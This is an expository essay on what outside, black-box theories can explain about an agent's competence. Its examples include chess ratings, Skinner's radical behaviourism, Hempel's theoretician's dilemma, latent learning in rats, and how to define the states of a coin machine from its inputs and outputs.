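# Explaining an agent's competence from the outside: black-box theories and narrow behaviourism

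## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists, engineers and philosophers often study an agent, such as a person, a rat or a computer program, without looking inside it. They watch what it does, change its circumstances, and build a theory from the results. People have argued since the early twentieth century over how much such a theory can explain. Some fear that it must end up like the psychology of B. F. Skinner (1904–90), a science of stimuli, responses and past rewards that excludes what the agent knows or wants. Others think that evidence gathered from outside can support a theory of what goes on inside, or at least enough of one to explain what the agent can do.

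Suppose a stranger puts a chess program online. Anyone can play it as often as they like, from any position, but they can't see the code, and the stranger won't answer questions about it. What could someone learn about the program's ability by playing it many times?

Quite a lot, starting with its strength. Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, on which a gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected share of the points. For a player rated D points above an opponent, the expected score per game is

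E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark that rates language models by their games against chess engines, treats the engines' ratings as fixed and looks for the one rating at which the model's expected scores add up to the points it actually won. The International Chess Federation publishes a table for much the same job, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) explains: a player who scores 50% has performed at the level of the opposition, and a player who scores 75% has performed 193 points above it. So if the visitor relays the program's moves to engines that average 2400, and it takes 15 points from 20 games, it has performed at 2593. The calculation needs only the results.

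The moves contain more information than the results. A strong engine can grade each move by its centipawn loss, which is how much worse the move is than the engine's own choice, in hundredths of a pawn. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes earlier methods that estimate strength from a player's departures from best play, and uses the same signal when updating the rating itself. The visitor can also set problems. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tested a chess network called BT4 on puzzles from mate in one to mate in five, with 20,000 positions at each depth up to mate in four and 5,000 at mate in five. This test needed only positions and replies, although the researchers also had access to the network's internals.

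A visitor who plays the program will have a much harder time learning how it finds its moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists three techniques that have produced grandmaster-level chess. Stockfish searches through moves and countermoves. Leela Chess Zero combines search with a network that learned by playing itself. Google DeepMind built a program that does no explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the value of every legal move from the board alone, and the best of them reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess. A visitor who has established that the stranger's program plays like a grandmaster still doesn't know which of these it resembles. The program's exact strength might be a hint, since Stockfish was rated 3652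 and Leela 3444 in April 2026, but those figures come from a rating list for engines and don't compare directly with a Lichess rating.

### Agents, black boxes and outside theories

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts. A chess program is an agent because it takes in positions and returns moves. Calling it an agent implies nothing about whether it is conscious. A black box is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs. The term describes how the system is studied more than the system itself, so the same program can be a black box to someone who sees only the positions and moves, but not to someone who can read its code.

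The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, imagined an engineer with a sealed box who may apply any voltage to the input terminals and observe what he can at the output terminals. In one real case he described, a secret bomb-sight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby thought a clinician testing a brain-damaged patient's speech and a psychologist watching a rat in a maze were in the same position.

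Ashby called the timed record of inputs and outputs the protocol. He concluded that everything one can know about the box comes from re-coding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more." His worked example has two possible inputs and four possible outputs, recorded at 17 successive moments. He sorts the record into a table that gives the next output for each combination of input and current output. Seven of the table's eight cells fill without contradiction, and the eighth stays empty because that combination never occurred.

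An outside theory of an agent uses only evidence from observing the agent and interacting with it. To cover what the agent *can* do, the theory has to go beyond the record of those observations, which in chess includes very few of the possible positions. Suppose an observer has watched a program force checkmate with king and rook against a lone king from thirty different positions. "It can win that ending" is a claim about thousands of positions that the observer has never set up. The claim needs some support besides the record, if only the assumption that the program will play new positions much as it played old ones. Much of the dispute is about which further assumptions a theorist may make, and in what terms.

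### Competence and performance

Competence is what an agent can do across a range of situations, including ones nobody has observed. Performance is what it does on a given occasion, when fatigue, motive, memory limits and the test itself can affect the result. If the stranger's program loses on time because the visitor's connection is slow, it has performed poorly, but we learn almost nothing about its competence.

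This problem arises in *LLM CHESS*, where a language model can fail in a game because it plays bad chess or because it doesn't follow the instructions for taking part. The benchmark therefore records the reason for each loss and measures instruction-following separately from move quality. Following instructions is also an ability, so a claim about competence has to specify which abilities it covers. A model may be fairly good at choosing chess moves but bad at playing chess through a particular interface.

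The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who drew it for knowledge of grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who knows the right form but says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake. Firestone, like most cognitive scientists, defines competence as the underlying knowledge, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. The definition in terms of ability is deliberately weaker, because if competence were an inner rule by definition, a theory with no inner terms could never be a theory of competence, and the main question would be settled without considering any arguments.

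Firestone's examples show how investigators can infer competence from performance without examining a brain, by designing a test that removes an obstacle to showing the ability. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry about gravity, which might mean that they don't expect things to fall, or only that they can't control their hands well. So psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. A new test for chimpanzees had the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

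People make rougher judgements of this sort all the time from cues such as how hard a task was and how often someone has succeeded before. Participants in experiments by Mercier (2026) accurately predicted how well another person would do at arithmetic.

Still, the psychologists measured only the infants' looking time. Firestone's conclusion that the infants "knew about gravity all along" goes further, because it attributes knowledge to them, which no one can observe directly.

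### Three senses of "external"

Whether that step is legitimate depends on how external a theory has to be. A theory can be external in its evidence, its vocabulary, or the causes it cites.

The visitor's evidence is external because it consists entirely of games. If the visitor writes that the program "overvalues its bishops" or "expects a queen trade", the vocabulary is not external, since those phrases refer to something about the program other than its moves. A strictly external vocabulary would allow only positions, moves, clock times and results. The causes a theory cites are separate from both its evidence and its vocabulary. To explain why the program gave up a bishop on move 20, one theorist might cite the position on the board and a training history in which similar sacrifices led to wins, while another might cite a calculation the program had just made.

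A theory can be external in one of these ways but not in another. Someone who compiles a huge table of positions and replies uses only external terms, but may still be sure that calculations inside the machine cause the moves. Someone else may use an inner term, saying that the program "knows" the Sicilian Defence, but add that this knowledge ultimately comes from the games it trained on.

A black-box explanation uses only evidence from outside the agent, but it may posit goals, knowledge or other inner states if these account for the behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of a person playing chess against a computer whose program they can't follow. The player assumes the computer has certain information and goals, works out the most rational move given these, and expects that move. The player starts with a high opinion of the computer's rationality and lowers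 it wherever the play turns out to be flawed. Dennett didn't claim that such a machine really has beliefs, only that ascribing beliefs to it is useful for explaining and predicting what it does.

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) compared thoughts to the tiny entities of theoretical physics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. Physicists posit those entities to explain what they can observe, and theorists posit thoughts to explain what people do and say. If the comparison holds, theorists can use terms for inner states even though all their evidence is external, just as physicists can use terms for the entities they posit.

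Narrow behaviourism here means theories that are external in all three ways. Their evidence is behaviour, their terms are stimuli, responses and reinforcement (consequences that make a response more frequent), and they locate the causes of behaviour in the environment and the agent's history with it. Neither "narrow behaviourism" nor "black-box theory" is an established term. Skinner, who comes closest to the narrow view, called his own position radical behaviorism and would have objected to calling it a black-box theory. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he wrote that the organism is not empty and that "it cannot adequately be treated simply as a black box". He accepted that something in the nervous system carries the effect of today's reinforcement over to tomorrow, but denied that it is an independent source of behaviour.

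### Behaviourism as an attitude and as a doctrine

The word "behaviourism" can refer to more than one of these views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in a loose sense, it names an attitude. Sellars counted anyone as a behaviourist who insists on confirming "hypotheses about psychological events in terms of behavioral criteria". If a man would behave exactly the same whether or not he believed that it was raining, nobody has grounds to say whether he believes it. Black-box explanation and most ordinary judgements of other people are behaviourist in this sense.

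Behaviourism in the strict sense is a family of doctrines. Methodological behaviourism holds that psychology should study behaviour and not mental states or internal information processing. Psychological behaviourism is a programme for explaining behaviour by external stimuli, responses, learning histories and, for some kinds of behaviour, reinforcement. Analytical behaviourism is a thesis about meaning, which holds that to say someone has a belief about rain is to say what she would tend to do in various situations. Skinner's version combined all three. The analytical form restricts vocabulary the least, since people can keep using mental words as long as those words can be translated into descriptions of behaviour.

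Authors use these names differently, which can mislead readers. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, reports that almost all experimental psychologists accept methodological behaviourism, while the "scientific" or "radical" kind is widely thought to be in decline. By "methodological" he means only that psychology must rest on behavioural, or at least publicly observable, data. That is close to the loose attitude, and it allows psychologists to theorise about memory and attention. The encyclopedia's definition rules such theories out, so under that definition his claim about psychologists would be false.

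The distinction between black-box theories and narrow behaviourism also doesn't fit the history of behaviourism neatly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* contrasts the scheme of Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments, S → R (a stimulus leads to a response), with Clark Hull's S & O → R, in which O stands for states of the organism such as drive and habit strength. Histories of behaviourism include Hull, but by the labels above he offered black-box explanations.

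### Enough for which purpose

Whether an outside theory is enough depends on its purpose. People may want to predict an agent, control it, explain what it can do, or decide whether it has a mind, and a theory that serves one of these purposes may not serve another.

A tournament organiser who wants to forecast the score of a match against the stranger's program can use its rating of 2593, though the rating won't help anyone guess the program's fourteenth move. An opponent who wants to steer the program into positions it plays badly needs a theory of its weaknesses, tested by setting up such positions. A student may ask why the program can find a mate in five at all. The rating doesn't answer this, because it only measures the ability that puzzles the student. Someone else may wonder whether the program understands chess. Even a perfect forecast of every move might not satisfy them if they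 think understanding depends on how the program arrives at its moves.

Dennett similarly thought that the best approach to a computer depends on one's role. Someone playing against it does best to treat it as rational, while someone redesigning it does best to think about how its parts should function. Someone repairing it does best to look at its physical state, since only physical knowledge predicts a breakdown. He considered the choice pragmatic and saw no inconsistency in switching between approaches.

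Skinner aimed chiefly to predict and control behaviour. His programme has succeeded at this in areas such as animal training and the treatment of phobias, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that even its harshest critics should give it some credit for these successes. Its best-known failure was in explaining language, where critics wanted to know how a speaker can produce and understand sentences that no one has ever reinforced.

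## What narrow behaviourism claims and where it fails

In 1953, Skinner published his main argument for leaving inner states out of his science. He grants that people have inner states and tries to show that a psychologist has no need to mention them.

Skinner's example was a glass of water. An experimenter who puts the glass in front of someone can make drinking more likely by withholding water beforehand, feeding them salt, or making them sweat, and very unlikely by getting them to drink a large amount first. Most people would say that these measures work by making the person more or less thirsty. Skinner asked what mentioning thirst adds to the explanation.

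### The three-link argument

The example contains a causal chain with three links: a treatment from outside (withholding water), an inner condition (thirst) and behaviour (drinking). Skinner assumed that the treatment determines the thirst and that the thirst determines the drinking. Write E for the environment, past and present, I for the inner condition and B for the behaviour. If I = f(E) and B = g(I), then

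B = g(f(E)),

so a law connects behaviour to the environment without mentioning I. His remaining premise was practical. Anyone who wants to predict or control the drinking has to go back to the environment anyway, since the advice to "make him thirsty" is useless without instructions for doing it. Skinner concluded that psychologists should study drinking directly as a function of deprivation, salt and the rest. Facts about thirst might throw light on that function, but they couldn't alter it.

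Skinner also thought that most talk of inner causes was circular. Observers usually can't detect thirst directly. If they infer it from the drinking, then "he drank because he was thirsty" only repeats that he drank. If they infer it from the hours he has gone without water, they already have the external cause. Skinner gave many examples of circular explanations, such as the professor who goes to the wrong classroom because he is absent-minded. Another example, about competence, is "he plays the piano well because of his musical ability", which describes a single set of facts twice. Similarly, saying that the stranger's chess program found a mate in five because it is good at tactics explains nothing if "good at tactics" only sums up the mates it has found.

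The charge is fair when a theorist invents a state for each act, but not when someone infers a state from one kind of behaviour and uses it to predict another. An observer who hears a man ask for a drink may infer that he is thirsty and predict that he will walk a mile to a tap, and that prediction could be wrong. Skinner's own vocabulary needs the same defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that food originally counted as a reinforcer only if presenting it made a response more frequent. "The rat presses the lever because food reinforced pressing" would explain nothing if the only evidence of reinforcement were the pressing itself.

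Skinner conceded that independent information about the inner condition would let someone predict the drinking without knowing its history, and that a current condition would be a better variable to work with than a past event. He thought such information was seldom available, but the history is often unavailable too. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, recounts an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone puts all but one of the required coins into a vending machine and walks off, and the next customer puts in one coin and gets a drink. That coin alone doesn't explain the sale, but the machine's state does, because the machine needed only one more coin.

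A behaviourist can answer that the earlier coins belong to the environment's history, so the law from E to B still holds. This is correct, but a customer who didn't see those coins can't apply the law.

### The argument from control

In *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science*, the behaviour analysts Hayes and Brownstein (1986) defended Skinner's conclusion by appealing to the aims of science, which they took to be prediction and control together. A scientist is part of the environment of the organisms she studies and can influence them only from there. A law that begins with a thought may help her predict what someone will do next, but it leaves out what she would have to do to produce the thought, so it is incomplete by their standard.

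Hayes and Brownstein treated thinking as behaviour, so for them "she did it because she thought of it" relates one piece of a person's behaviour to another. Good Monopoly players may also tend to be good at poker, but few people would say that someone plays poker well *because* she plays Monopoly well. Most would look for something that explained both skills. Yet many people are satisfied to hear that she plays poker well because she is intelligent or self-confident, an explanation Hayes and Brownstein considered defective in the same way.

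Narrow behaviourists didn't count every successful means of control as an explanation. A robber with a gun can control where money goes, but that doesn't explain why people give to charity. An explanation also needs enough scope and precision. They did think control was the best check on how a theorist had divided up the situation. If changing one stimulus changes the behaviour and changing another doesn't, the first is probably the relevant one.

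Hayes and Brownstein used "external" to mean outside the organism's behaviour, not necessarily outside its skin, and they allowed for an "internal environment". This makes the argument easier to defend but means it rules out less. Skinner wrote in 1953 that nobody could directly alter neural processes at the right moment in an animal's life. Researchers can now do this in some cases with implanted electrodes, and by Hayes and Brownstein's definition the current would count as an environmental variable.

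Someone who cares only about control may still need to know about beliefs. A teacher might realise that a pupil gets fractions wrong because he believes that multiplying always makes a number bigger. She can change the belief only from outside, perhaps by showing him half of half a cake, but she wouldn't have known to choose that demonstration without a theory of what he believed. Hayes and Brownstein accepted that people with other goals may reasonably prefer other theories, as long as they are open about their goals. Their example was someone who explains a car's motion by its pistons and spark plugs. Their argument therefore gives little guidance to someone who wants to know how an agent can do something.

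### What Skinner admitted and what he excluded

Skinner accepted that people have thoughts and feelings, though critics often accuse him of denying it. That denial was closer to the position of John Watson, who founded behaviourism as a movement. Watson held that science can deal only with what is publicly observable, and sometimes wrote as though nothing else existed. Skinner rejected the requirement of public agreement, and thought an observation of a private event, such as a toothache, could be as scientific as one of a lever press. He refused to treat the organism simply as a black box, but left it to physiologists to discover what goes on inside.

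In the second part of *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, Moore (2013) distinguishes two kinds of private event: feelings and sensations, and covert behaviour such as talking silently to oneself. Skinner (1989) maintained in *The Origins of Cognitive Thought* that what a person feels is a condition of the body, and that the word for a feeling almost always comes from a word for its cause. In *Selection by consequences*, which went online two decades after his death, Skinner (2010) attributed human behaviour to natural selection and the social environment that people have evolved, as well as to individual reinforcement.

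He did exclude beliefs, goals and expectations as causes in their own right. A silent thought can occur between a stimulus and an action, but the psychologist must then explain the thought, the action and the connection between them by external events. Hayes and Brownstein preferred not to call the thought a cause at all. The restriction also rules out the inner variables of other behaviourists, such as Hull and Edward Tolman, whom Moore classes as mentalists for using them.

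Moore treats a disposition, or tendency to act in certain ways, as an effect of past contingencies, meaning which actions had which consequences in which circumstances. If so, when we say that a woman can swim, we describe a result of her history without identifying anything about her that explains why she stays afloat in a lake she has never swum in before.

### The matching law

These restrictions didn't prevent behaviourists from finding quantitative laws. The best known is the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961 after experiments on how pigeons divide their pecks between two keys. Each key pays on a variable-interval schedule: food becomes available after an unpredictable wait with a fixed average, and the next peck on that key collects it. If B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ the numbers of rewards actually obtained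 from them, then once the bird has had long training

B₁ / B₂ = R₁ / R₂.

Suppose food becomes available on average every minute on the left key and every three minutes on the right. A bird that keeps checking both keys will collect about 60 rewards an hour from the left and 20 from the right, so the left key should get 60/80, or 75%, of the pecks. An observer can count everything in the equation from outside, and the equation has no term for what the bird expects or prefers.

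One of Herrnstein's former students, Staddon, doubts that the law reveals much about the pigeon. To get exact matching, Herrnstein had to impose a delay of about 1.5 seconds whenever the bird switched keys. Without the delay, animals tend to undermatch, for example by choosing 2 to 1 when the rewards come 3 to 1. With a much longer delay they overmatch. A later version of the law accommodates this with two extra parameters:

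B₁ / B₂ = b (R₁ / R₂)^s,

where b is a bias towards one key and s is the bird's sensitivity to the ratio of rewards. For a bird with no bias that chooses 2 to 1 when the rewards are 3 to 1, s = log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The equation now fits, but the switching delay that moves s up or down still doesn't appear in it.

Staddon also argues that the procedure itself pushes animals towards matching. The longer a bird neglects a key, the more likely the next peck there is to produce food, so almost any tendency to go where the food is will occasionally send the bird back. A key that the bird never pecks yields no rewards, so the ratio of pecks automatically matches the ratio of rewards when the bird uses only one key. In 1983 he and John Hinson simulated several rules for when to stay and when to switch, and the results of all of them fitted the generalised matching law with no bias. A psychologist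 could therefore predict how a bird will divide its pecks without knowing which of these rules, if any, it follows from one peck to the next.

Reinforcement doesn't always predict behaviour so well, even in the laboratory. In 1948 Skinner fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and concluded that each bird came to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded the birds' behaviour in much more detail. One bird, fed every 12 seconds, at first reliably had its head in the food magazine when food came. By Skinner's account that behaviour should have become stronger, but after seven sessions the bird was pecking instead, and pecking had never before coincided with food. Staddon thinks the pecking probably came from Pavlovian conditioning to the time interval, so a behaviourist can still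 try to explain it, though not by accidental reinforcement.

### The theoretician's dilemma

The three-link argument would apply to any science that mentions things nobody can observe directly. Its general form belongs to an older debate among the empiricist philosophers of the Vienna Circle. According to Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022), they regarded anything without a firm basis in experiment as dangerous speculation. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, divided the vocabulary of science into observational terms, which people can apply by looking or measuring, and theoretical terms such as "molecule" or "drive". Theoretical terms are meant to connect observable events with one another. If they do, a law could state those connections directly, and if they don't, science has no use for them, so it seems scientists can drop them either way. Hempel quoted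 Skinner's argument as a source of the dilemma, along with a similar remark by Hull.

Sometimes the argument works. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, because some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so we can replace the term with that calculation and lose nothing.

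Hempel answered that many theoretical terms aren't abbreviations of this kind. His example treats "white phosphorus" as a theoretical term. The theory includes the statements that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and burns the skin. It also implies that white phosphorus will burst into flame in air warmer than about 30°C. A chemist who finds a substance with the first three properties can infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and then predict that it will catch fire in warm air.

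The original statements don't logically imply that anything with the garlic smell and the other signs will catch fire, since each concerns only what happens *if* the substance is white phosphorus. The logician William Craig had shown how to replace a formal theory with one that has the same observational consequences and no theoretical terms, but his method preserves only deductive consequences. The chemist predicted fire by first inferring inductively, from the smell and the other signs, that the substance was phosphorus. The replacement theory, which lacks that term, gives no basis for the inference. Hempel therefore rejected the premise that theoretical terms become unnecessary once they serve their purpose.

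A defender of the dilemma might suggest adding a law that connects the smell and the other signs directly to catching fire, but such a law is harder to justify if nobody has observed them together. Suppose experiments show that depriving rats of water makes them drink and press a lever for water, and that feeding them salt makes them drink, but nobody has tested whether salt makes them press the lever. A psychologist who thinks that both treatments produce thirst has a reason to expect that it will. Skinner's equation can include the result afterwards, but the three known relations don't imply it.

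The algebra in the three-link argument is correct, and anyone who had the complete function from histories to actions could predict behaviour without inner terms. But no psychologist has this function, so anyone who makes a claim about competence needs some other way to infer behaviour in situations that haven't been recorded.

### Beliefs and desires

Analytical behaviourists hoped to translate mental words into descriptions of behaviour. In books published in 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised an objection now named after them both: a belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with desires. A woman who believes she has a dental appointment at two o'clock will turn up if she wants to keep it. If she dreads the dentist, she may go to the cinema instead, even though her belief is the same. A translation of her belief therefore has to mention her desires, which can't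 themselves be translated without mentioning her beliefs.

The trade-off between belief and desire can also make it hard to decide what someone believes. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) describes Sam, a respected art critic who buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that the paintings are poor and be helping his son out of love, or love may have led him to think they are good. In the first case he would presumably never admit it, so his behaviour might be the same in both.

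One behaviourist reply is to translate a large group of mental terms at once. For example, a theorist could define "believes" and "wants" together by saying that a person has two states, one produced by evidence and the other by need, which together cause various actions. This avoids defining the words in terms of each other. But the definition mentions states of the person that cause behaviour, so it is a black-box explanation, which a narrow behaviourist can't use.

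Another reply is to give up translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine agreed that mental terms can't be translated away, and concluded that science should do without them. Skinner did offer translations of some mental terms, but his experiments didn't depend on them. An experimenter who keeps a pigeon hungry can treat hours without food as the variable and needn't mention that the pigeon wants to eat. The Chisholm–Geach objection is therefore strongest against analytical behaviourism.

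The same problem arises outside the laboratory, where nobody has arranged the motives in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has often been rewarded for pointing at ice cream. That history will have no effect if he doesn't recognise the ice cream in front of him, or if he wants to hide it from somebody. A behaviourist might reply that the man's other experiences explain this too, but would then have to find out which ones.

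*Intentional Behaviorism Revisited* (Foxall, 2008) uses the example of Oedipus, who intentionally married Jocasta but didn't intentionally marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. A description of the physical events contains only one woman and one wedding, so it doesn't distinguish what he meant to do from what he did by mistake. The behaviourist William Baum replied that sentences about intentions are just verbal behaviour. Foxall agreed that behaviourists could study other people's use of such sentences, but objected that behaviourists also use them in their own explanations, despite having adopted a vocabulary that excludes them.

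Foxall doesn't dispute that radical behaviourism predicts and influences behaviour successfully, both in laboratories and in open settings. He thinks it fails to explain why a person's behaviour continues from one setting to another, and gives no way to choose between rival interpretations of complex behaviour. Behaviourists often fill the gap by assuming a suitable learning history. Learned behaviour always has some history behind it, but an assumed history can't be checked, and in that respect it is no better than the inner causes Skinner ridiculed.

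### Abilities that go beyond their history

The most famous attack on Skinner, Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, concerned the ability to use language. By the age of four or five, children can understand and produce an almost unlimited number of sentences they have never heard. They learn words quickly, and they don't seem to need detailed reinforcement. No adult has to reward a child again and again for saying "house" in front of a house. The child's history contains a limited number of utterances and rewards, so it seems unable to account for an ability that covers far more sentences.

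Chomsky also objected to Skinner's use of the word "stimulus". Skinner had suggested that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky pointed out that the person might equally have said that it was hanging too low, or that it clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner would have to name a different property as the stimulus for each remark. If an observer can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, the observer can't use it to predict the response. Skinner had found the same circularity in explanations that appeal to thirst and absent-mindedness.

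Behaviourists had several answers. In a long reply to the review in 1970, Kenneth MacCorquodale said that Chomsky had treated Skinner's book as a finished theory of speech when it was a hypothesis. Skinner called such work "interpretation", by which he meant using principles established where control is possible to explain what nobody can yet control. Hayes and Brownstein compared it to astronomy, which explains the stars with physics tested on Earth. A behaviourist can also point out that reinforcement doesn't have to come from adults, since a child may find it rewarding just to hear herself sound like her parents.

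Skinner included natural selection among the causes of behaviour, so he could accept that children are born with some dispositions that help them learn to speak. But he couldn't accept Chomsky's explanation that children have inner rules of grammar. Whether any such rules are innate is a separate question, because an ability can go far beyond the examples someone learned from without grammar being innate. Researchers still disagree about how much of grammar is innate.

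Behaviourists explain novel behaviour by generalisation. A child who has learned to say "the boy's shoe" and "the boy's hat" may come to say "the boy's bicycle" because the new situation resembles the old ones. This probably explains some new sentences. To explain all of them, a behaviourist would have to say which resemblances matter before hearing what the child says.

Dennett (1978), in *Skinner skinned*, illustrates the difficulty with a robbery. A man who has never been held up before hands his wallet to someone with a gun, although he has never been rewarded for doing so. The behaviourist has to say that his action belongs to some larger class that has been rewarded, but it's hard to specify this class by physical stimuli and movements. It would have to include responses to knives, bombs and threatening letters, and actions as different as opening a safe and lying on the floor. These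 cases are alike in that the person believes he is in danger and wants to avoid harm.

Dennett thought Skinner had mixed up several objections to mental explanation, some of them bad, but that a good one lay behind them. If a psychologist explains intelligent behaviour by an intelligent agent inside the head, the intelligence still needs explaining. Skinner concluded that mental explanations should be kept out of science, while Dennett concluded that they are unfinished. A psychologist can explain an action by a belief as long as someone can later explain how simpler, unintelligent processes produce that belief. Similarly, a programmer who describes the instructions behind a chess program's move explains how the program chose it, but doesn't show that the program made no choice.

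Much of Skinner's analysis of how consequences change behaviour survives these objections, which a behaviourist might say concern only his reasons for avoiding mental terms. But that analysis alone doesn't identify what the man's response to the gun has in common with the responses he learned before. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett thought human behaviour had already shown that a satisfactory theory must give inner representations a role, though he allowed that a theory at another level might eliminate them.

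## Inner states defined from the outside

In 1930, Tolman and his colleague C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran through a difficult maze. The first group found food at the end of every successful run, the second never did, and the third found none for ten days and then found food from day 11 on (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*). Each day the experimenters counted the rats' wrong turns and averaged them for each group.

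After day 11, the third group's errors soon fell to the level of the rats that had always found food, and then below it. If rats learned only through reward, the third group would have started as beginners on day 11 and improved gradually, as the first group had in its first few days. The rats that never found food also improved, but much less. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the maze all along and began to use what they had learned once there was food to reach. He called this latent learning.

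### Why the present stimulus isn't enough

The third group first found food at the end of the run on day 11, so it could not affect their turns until day 12. On that day, a rat from this group and a rat from the group that never found food are both hungry and standing at the same junction in the same maze, but the rat that ate in the maze the day before is less likely to enter a blind alley. A rule that goes from the present stimulus to a response has to give the two rats the same chance of a wrong turn, so no rule of this kind can fit the results, however complicated it is.

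The rule still fails if it includes the number of past rewards. A rat in the third group on day 12 and a rat in the first group on day 2 have each found food once. The rat on day 12 makes far fewer mistakes, so its ten unrewarded runs must have made a difference too.

Ormrod also describes an experiment in which Elliott gave one group of rats bran mash at the end of a maze and another group sunflower seeds, which rats like less. The rats that got mash ran faster. On the tenth day he switched them to seeds, and they slowed down until they were running more slowly than the rats that had always received seeds, even though both groups were now running the same maze for the same food.

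These results are easy to overstate. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He lists persistent errors in them, including the claims that the latent-learning experiments proved reinforcement unnecessary and that behavioural theories couldn't explain the results. A behaviourist could suggest, for instance, that the experimenters unintentionally rewarded the rats by lifting them out of the maze. Jensen also objects to textbooks that present Skinner as a stimulus–response theorist. Skinner's explanations included an organism's history, so he could accept that two rats with different pasts will act differently at the same junction.

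The experiment therefore counts against theories that ignore the past. But no two rats have exactly the same past, which is a problem for theories that include it. If every difference between histories might matter, we can't use what happened to one rat to predict what another will do. The theorist has to say which differences matter.

### Histories that make no difference

Fodor's vending machine, which sold a drink for one coin because someone had already paid the rest, is simple enough that we can solve this problem completely for it. Suppose it takes coins of 5 and 10. It gives a drink as soon as it has received 15 or more, keeps any excess, and starts again from zero. An observer sees only which coins go in and whether a drink comes out.

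A table like Ashby's, with a cell for each combination of input and current output, fails here. After a coin that produces nothing, a 5 sometimes produces a drink and sometimes doesn't, so the same cell would need two different entries. The observer needs something other than the current output to tell these cases apart.

The mathematician Anil Nerode published a suitable definition in 1958, and John Myhill had published a closely related one the year before. Call the series of coins that a machine has received so far its history. Two histories *h* and *k* are equivalent if, whatever coins come next, the machine gives the same outputs to those coins after *h* as after *k*. In symbols, with *w* for a series of further inputs,

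h ~ k if and only if out(w after h) = out(w after k) for every w.

A state is a class of equivalent histories. The definition mentions only inputs and outputs, so someone who has never opened the machine can use it.

Two histories can be equivalent even if they looked quite different at the time. A customer who inserts a 5 and then a 10 gets a drink, while a machine fresh from the factory has never given anybody one. From then on, though, the two machines respond alike to any series of coins. The coin machine has three states, which we can name after the money that counts towards the next drink:

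| State | Some histories that lead to it | If the next coin is 5 | If the next coin is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no coins; 5, 10; 10, 10 | nothing; go to 5 | nothing; go to 10 |
| 5 | 5; 10, 5, 5 | nothing; go to 10 | drink; go to 0 |
| 10 | 10; 5, 5 | drink; go to 0 | drink; go to 0 |

There can't be fewer than three states, because a single coin can tell any two of them apart. A 10 coin gets a drink from a machine in state 5 but not from one in state 0. A 5 coin gets a drink from a machine in state 10 but not from one in state 5. Either coin gets a drink from a machine in state 10 but not from one in state 0.

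Showing that there are no other states takes a little more work, because the definition refers to every possible continuation, and there are infinitely many. But two equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same coin follows both. So it is enough to check that each of the three states, followed by each coin, leads to one of the same three, as it does in all six cells on the right of the table.

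Those six cells cover every history, including all 1,024 different series of ten coins and the more than a million series of twenty. Suppose someone inserts thirty-seven 5s and then a 10, which perhaps nobody has ever done. The first thirty-six 5s buy twelve drinks, the last one leaves the machine in state 5, and the 10 produces another drink. The table is a theory of what the machine can do, including in situations that nobody has observed.

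It also shows how something can change a system without any visible effect. When a machine in state 0 receives a 5, nothing comes out. If the next coin is also a 5, again nothing comes out, just as if the first coin had never gone in. Only a 10 would have revealed the difference. For the rats in the third group, the ten days in the maze were like the first 5, and the food was like the 10.

### A bigger machine with the same three states

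Suppose an engineer opens a second coin machine and finds five internal settings. Two are at zero, one used after an exact payment and the other after an overpayment. One is at 5. The last two are at 10, one used when the customer has inserted a single 10 and the other when the customer has inserted two 5s.

*Experiments with Finite State Machines* (Saranakomana, 1975) sets out a procedure for removing redundant settings. It first groups together settings that give the same output to each single input. For this machine that produces three groups: the two zeros, the 5, and the two 10s. It then splits any group whose settings lead to different groups when they receive the same coin. Both zeros lead to the 5 if the coin is a 5, and to a 10 if it is a 10. Both 10s lead to a zero, whichever coin comes next. Nothing needs splitting, so the procedure stops and the five settings reduce to the same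 three states as before.

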